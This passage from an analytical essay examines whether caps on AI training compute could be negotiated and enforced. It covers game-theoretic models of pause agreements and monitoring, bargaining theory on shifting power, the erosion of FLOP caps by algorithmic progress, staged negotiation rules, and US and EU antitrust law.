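Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject this whole approach. They argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is general-purpose, so the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument. They want the United States to deny chips and chipmaking equipment to China and its allies and to develop AI as fast as possible.

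Their example is a good objection to a treaty that would allow some uses of a model and ban others, but not to a training cap, which would apply whatever the model was for. They add that GPU-hours are also unsuited to inspections or ceilings, but they give little argument for this, and the export controls they favour also depend on knowing where chips go.

Their prediction that China would cheat while American courts made American companies comply is better supported. Export controls are already being evaded, and a Reuters review they cite found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. They also note that other governments knew Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty and did nothing effective about it. Better inspections wouldn't have solved that problem. A cap works only if the party harmed by a breach is willing to respond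 and still has time to do so.

### Gan's agreement clock

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this problem for two countries, a leader and a follower, that pause capabilities research for 36 months while safety research continues. A pause is the strictest possible cap. Either country can secretly resume, and if inspectors report this in time, the other can restart its own programme. Each country's payoffs before the cost of inspections are:

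| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan gets these numbers by valuing survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. The countries share the 4 equally unless only one of them advances. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

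A country that discovers a breach in time will resume racing, because its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. Its threat to respond to a breach is therefore credible.

Let m be the intensity of monitoring, defined as the average number of findings a month while one country is cheating. Let w be the response window, the number of months in which the victim can still recover its position. Inspectors then catch the cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw), and cheating doesn't pay if

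e^(−mw) ≤ (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.68

This is the worked model's test with different payoffs, and it requires a 32% chance of timely detection instead of 48%. Taking logarithms gives the lower bound on monitoring, m ≥ 0.383/w, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and a mutual pause yields only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept m above 1.5/27 = 0.056. This upper bound is compatible with the lower bound only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

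At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The model implies that 81% of its initial progress comes from the spread of the leader's methods, and this source dries up as the gap closes. Meanwhile, both countries continue to install chips. As in Gan's model of three developers, compute doubles every six months. This doubles the speed of research every year, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster:

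| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed | Payoff from cooperation after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the inspections would cost more than the pause was worth. The gap between the two countries' models wouldn't have changed, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the danger.

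### How much the dates depend on assumptions

| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 or later |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
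| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

By month 31.8, the pause would end before a cheat could catch up, so the model no longer applies and cooperation doesn't necessarily fail. Gan estimates that matched safety research would cut the mutual pause's risk by about a third, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6 and makes a window of 5.44 months sufficient.

It would be a mistake to treat any of these dates as a forecast. Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence to guide the values chosen for survival and control. The model also fixes the leader's catch-up window at 12 months, although growing compute would help a secret programme by the leader too. If this window also shrinks from its initial 12 months, cooperation can hold only until month 12.4. Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, and Gan doesn't analyse how the countries might renegotiate.

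Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out all 36 months, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the end of the takeoff period first. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it to coerce its rival.

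The model also shows only that cooperation can be an equilibrium, and racing remains one too. At the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would get away with it 68% of the time.

Greater danger can make the pause harder to enforce. If Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from the underlying scenario, in which a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather wait than respond to a breach. Its threat to respond becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. With a 28% risk from racing, the threat is credible immediately, but the pause is so slightly better than a race that it can hold for only 0.1 months.

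Gan's finding that the response window shrinks is more robust than the dates. In every version that Gan tests, the window is shorter after two years than at the start, unless it was zero to begin with. This is a problem for the plan in *AI 2040*, which includes a five-year pause. The plan limits growth in hardware production to fourfold a year, but that wouldn't slow the shrinking, because Gan's assumed doubling every six months is the same rate. The window would stop shrinking if the follower's compute stopped growing, which gives negotiators a reason to limit chip production as well as training.

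### Promises that power shifts undermine

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains why two states can fail to keep a bargain that both prefer to war, even when neither has private information. Suppose each state has a 60% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40% chance if its rival does, and war costs each state 8% of what they are fighting over. Each would do better to attack unless a peaceful bargain gave it at least 52%, and no division gives both sides that much. If war cost each side 15%, any division between 45–55 and 55–45 would hold.

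A secret training run resembles a first strike if a head start greatly improves the chance of winning. If the loser is permanently eliminated as a rival, repeating the game doesn't deter cheating, because the loser can't retaliate. The earlier calculation about patience assumes that the loser can always go back to racing. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often eliminate every possible bargain, and thinks they are more likely to narrow the range of bargains and make other problems worse.

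Bargains can also fail because one side expects to grow stronger. The stronger side will later demand better terms, and it can't credibly promise not to. Its rival may attack now, not because it expects to be attacked later but because it fears the peace it would have to accept. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, meaning what remains after each side gets as much as it could secure by force. Suppose war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and one side's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If both are very patient, the declining side prefers to fight when

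Δ(1 − d) > d

If war destroys 10% of the prize, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 30%, the rise must exceed 43 points.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. If superintelligence would be decisive, the expected shift in power is about as large as possible. A cap could help by slowing the shift, if both sides expect the cap to last.

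In the worked model, a growing chip supply causes a milder version of the same problem. When developer 2 has only enough chips for 0.10 units of compute, a cap of 0.086 gives it a payoff of 0.195, slightly more than racing. Once it has plenty of chips, racing would give it 0.25, so developer 1 knows when it signs that developer 2 will break the agreement unless developer 2's cap rises to at least 0.141.

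Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting the sources of its new strength. A country whose chip production was growing fast might therefore accept a production limit. Handing over chips as a side payment, by contrast, strengthens the recipient in later talks. In 1939, Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Chips are easier to trade than islands because they can be transferred in small quantities. According to Fearon, this kind of bargain fails only if even the smallest possible transfer would abruptly change the balance of power.

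### When better algorithms weaken the cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a fixed FLOP cap would soon lose its effect. If benefit and danger in the worked model both depend on capability, then after about four and a half months, caps of one-sixth each would allow the same capability as caps of 0.25 did at the start. Developers would use 0.25 each in a race, so the caps would no longer restrain them.

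To have the same effect, the caps would have to fall by two-thirds every year. Negotiators could write such a schedule into the treaty, but they would have to guess the rate of progress. Suppose they assume that algorithms improve threefold a year:

| Actual improvement each year | Payoff of each developer after one year | Situation after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.259 | Payoff of 0.232, so both would rather race |
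| Threefold | 0.272 | Payoff of 0.272 |
| Fourfold | 0.262 | The caps no longer restrain anyone |

After one year, both developers still prefer the treaty to a race even if the guess is wrong. After two years, an error in either direction leaves the treaty useless. Yearly revisions would avoid this, but they would give developers a reason to misreport their progress. A developer with better secret algorithms gets more out of the same number of FLOP, and disclosing them could lower the cap.

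Scher and colleagues would let a council led by the United States and China change the thresholds. They would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, including much work on algorithms. The ban would keep the cap effective for longer. Inspectors can't count research ideas as they can chips, so the proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers.

Lower caps are also harder to verify. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a training run that needs 10,000 H100s today will need about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. The chips would then fit in little more than a shipping container, instead of a data centre that satellites can usually find. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of enforcement do.

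### Negotiating in stages

Governments would have to revise a treaty like this repeatedly, and the order of the negotiations can affect the result. Suppose neither developer in the worked model can train without an agreement. At first, developer 2 has only enough chips for 0.10, and Nash's solution sets the caps at 0.18 and 0.10. Developer 2 then obtains plenty of chips, and the two renegotiate. If they fail to agree, the existing treaty stays in force.

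| | Cap on developer 1 | Cap on developer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, one negotiation after developer 2 has its chips | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Nash, one negotiation before and one after | 0.213 | 0.120 |
| Egalitarian, in either case | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Under Nash's solution, the early treaty becomes the new disagreement point and preserves developer 1's advantage, so developer 1 wants to sign quickly and developer 2 wants to wait for its chips. Under the egalitarian rule, the first treaty gives both developers caps of 0.10 and equal payoffs. Equal gains from there bring each to one-sixth, so neither benefits from changing the order.

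Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, showed that this holds generally. Under a few standard conditions, only rules that keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio give the same result in stages as in a single negotiation. If the rule must also treat identical parties alike, only the egalitarian rule remains. The utilitarian rule would also end at one-sixth each here, but developer 1 would veto the change because its payoff would fall from 0.315 to 0.272.

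This is a strong practical argument for equal gains, because delay is dangerous and most plans for limiting AI start small. However, governments could still misstate their payoffs to get better terms.

An expiry date is another solution. If the old treaty lapses before the new talks, the developers bargain from scratch, and the earlier terms give neither an advantage under any bargaining rule. But if the talks run late, no cap applies. If the developers would race without a cap, a short extension of the old caps would be safer, though whichever side liked those caps would then have a reason to stall.

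### When competition law would forbid a cap

Companies that agreed on caps among themselves could break antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors simply agree to limit output, American courts usually condemn the agreement without examining its effects. A training cap limits research and one of its inputs rather than sales, so a court might consider its effects, but a safety argument might still fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers claimed that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable and said such arguments should be made to Congress.

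Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically mentions agreements that limit production, technical development or investment. It exempts an agreement only if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. Unlike that agreement, a compute cap might serve the public interest, but the case shows that an agreement over technology can be an illegal cartel even if it fixes no prices.

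The legal position depends heavily on who decides:

| Arrangement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A company slows down by its own independent decision | Lawful |
| Competitors agree on caps | Probably illegal unless they can show benefits that the law recognizes |
| Competitors jointly lobby for a legal cap | Generally protected in the United States |
| Officials informally encourage competitors to agree | No automatic protection |
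| A law sets the caps | Lawful for companies to obey |

The fourth row matters for arrangements like the White House accord. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of the oil companies' scheme did not give the companies antitrust immunity. The accord's signatories would therefore want Congress's authorization before using their regular meetings to negotiate caps.

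A private cap would also be difficult to enforce. Article 101 makes prohibited agreements void, and American courts generally won't enforce them either, so a company couldn't sue a rival for exceeding its cap. It could only threaten to race again, and it would need to detect the breach in time. The companies might hire inspectors to compare their training runs, but the inspectors' records could become evidence of the illegal agreement.
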